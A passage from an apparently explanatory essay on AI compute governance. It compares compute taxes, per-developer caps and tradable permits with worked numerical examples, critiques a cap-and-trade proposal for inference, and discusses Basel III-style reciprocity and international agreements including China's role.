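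Belfield expects the agreement to encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking. Smuggled chips now provide so much of China's compute that the assessments he described in 2024, most of which found diversion to be relatively small, look outdated. He also expects complaints that the agreement divides the world into countries that may have advanced AI and countries that may not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, would have reason to object.

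#### The power to cut a developer off

A regulator that can withhold compute can also abuse that power. A government could deny chips to a company that criticised it, and a year without new chips might do damage that no later court ruling could repair. Chips that officials could disable remotely would be even more dangerous, because a hacker or a hostile state might learn to disable them too.

Legislators could reduce this risk by publishing the conditions for access, applying the same ones to every developer and letting companies appeal before a cut-off takes effect. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed limits on risk, the government would average several assessors' estimates for each company, using the same weights for every company. Belfield lists multiparty control among possible chip features. If a shutdown needed approval from both a regulator and a court, for example, neither could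 act alone. Each safeguard would slow the government in an emergency, so a law might allow short suspensions on weaker evidence than long ones.

### Taxes, caps and tradable permits

Once a government has decided whose compute to count, it still has to choose how to limit it. It could tax R&D compute, set a fixed cap for each developer, or issue a limited number of permits that developers can trade.

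The choice matters most when developers differ in wealth. The large developer from the earlier examples values its next thousand chips at 60 − 0.1*c* million dollars a year when it already uses *c* thousand. The start-up from those examples values its next thousand at $80 million a year but has only $200 million a year to spend. Chips cost $20 million per thousand, and each rule applies only to R&D. The table gives chip quantities in thousands.

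| Rule | Large developer | Start-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Tax of $10 million per thousand chips | 300 | 6.7 | 307 |
| Cap of 300 for each developer | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| Permits for 307, sold at auction | 300 | 6.7 | 307 |
| Permits for 307, free in proportion to past use | 298 | 9.1 | 307 |

The tax and the auction have the same effect because permits sell for $10 million per thousand. The large developer pays the government $3 billion a year. The start-up pays only $67 million, but that is a third of its budget. The fixed cap does not affect the start-up.

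The large developer accumulates auctioned permits because it has more money, not better uses for them. Another thousand chips would be worth $80 million a year to the start-up and only $30 million to the large developer, but the start-up has nothing left to bid. The large developer might also buy permits it doesn't need in order to stop a rival from growing. Buying all the permits the start-up uses would cost less than $100 million a year, which is little to a company with billions in cash.

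Free permits help the start-up in the table because they are allocated by past use, and it already has some. A company founded a month later would get none, while the large developer's free permits would be worth about $3 billion a year. Free permits can therefore entrench incumbents more than a tax does.

A better way to protect small developers is to exempt the first 10,000 chips that each corporate group uses. Under the tax, the start-up would then keep all its research, and the large developer would still cut its own to 300,000 chips. The government would need to count all of a group's chips together, or a large developer could split itself into many exempt ones.

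A tax is also risky when the government doesn't know how much developers value research. Suppose the large developer's next thousand chips are really worth 80 − 0.1*c* million dollars. The same tax would leave it with 500,000 chips instead of 300,000. Permits would hold the total at 307,000, but their auction price would rise to about $30 million per thousand, and the start-up could afford only about 4,000 chips. A government that cares mainly about pace should therefore prefer a cap or permits, with some protection for developers with little cash.

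#### The 2026 cap-and-trade proposal

Bornstein and Bedi describe a permit system for AI in some detail, but they designed it to make AI more efficient. They want to reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete. Their system limits only inference, because they think a cap on developing models would be harsh and damage research.

In their model, a company performs *x* operations for inference. More operations improve its results, with the remaining error falling as *x*⁻ᵏ, where *k* is a positive number. Each operation costs *a*. The company has permits for *F* operations and can sell *y* of them at a price *b*, or buy more, in which case *y* is negative. It chooses *x* and *y* to

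maximise −*x*⁻ᵏ − *ax* + *by*, subject to *x* + *y* ≤ *F*.

Without permits, the best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). With them it is

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)),

which is always smaller, because every operation now uses up a permit that the company could have sold. If *k* = 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, the company performs 7.1 operations instead of 10.

The number of permits, *F*, doesn't appear in the answer and affects only how many permits the company buys or sells. Bornstein and Bedi assume the price *b* rather than deriving it from the number of permits in the market. If a government issued too many, the price could fall almost to zero, and the reduction would disappear. The companies in the model also have no budgets, so the model can't show whether the richest companies would accumulate the permits.

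The proposed allocation is better suited to promoting efficiency than to pacing AI development. Each company would get permits in proportion to its recent number of operations multiplied by a benchmark for energy use per operation. A company that used 20% less energy per operation than the benchmark could perform 25% more operations than before, or sell its spare permits. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies would earn money this way. But if the permits covered R&D, a start-up that sold them would give up its right to do the research they covered.

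Each company's allocation would also include an "assistance factor", which the government could lower to penalise monopolistic behaviour, among other things. That would give officials the company-by-company discretion that uniform compute rules are supposed to avoid.

A limit on inference alone could even speed up AI development. A developer that ran short of permits could move its chips to research, which needs no permits. The AI Futures Project's inference floor would instead push developers to move chips from research to inference.

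### Applying one another's limits

Bank regulators have a partial solution to the problem of countries with looser rules. Under Basel III, when a country raises the capital buffer it requires against credit booms, other members apply the same buffer to their own banks' lending there, up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with 60% of its loans at home, where the buffer is zero, and 40% in a country with a 2% buffer must hold an overall buffer of 0.8%. This reduces the kind of leakage that Aiyar and colleagues measured in Britain.

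The Basel formula would need a change to work for compute, because a developer can do much of its research wherever it has chips, while a bank that wants to lend to British companies can't move those companies elsewhere. If countries weighted their limits by the location of the chips, a developer with half its chips under a 70% inference floor and half under none would face an overall floor of 35%. It could lower that further by moving more chips to countries without a floor.

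The limit would have to follow the developer instead. The Emirates, for example, could apply the American floor to American companies' data centres in Abu Dhabi. A developer might then move its headquarters to a country with no floor, so members would also need a common minimum. They would have to agree on how to count chips and what qualifies as R&D, and let one another's auditors in. A country that earns money from data centres has little reason to accept these terms unless it would otherwise lose access to chips, so reciprocity would probably depend on something like Belfield's agreement.

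Such arrangements take time. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on its inspection model only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The US could act alone to regulate its own developers much sooner, through company-level duties, consolidated counting and auditors.

Critics object that acting alone would favour foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project replies that the US could slow down, using some of its lead, and then speed up again. The group would tighten the limits if China regulated its own companies and relax them if China accelerated. Experience with auditors at home could also make a later treaty easier to design. The group believes an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year if the US acted alone.

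China's participation is the hardest part. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-China rivalry and fear of espionage. An agency of allies could stop developers from moving to a compute haven in a country that depends on its members for chips. But it would have little control over Chinese developers that use domestic or smuggled chips, so its members could keep strict limits only while their lead over China lasted.
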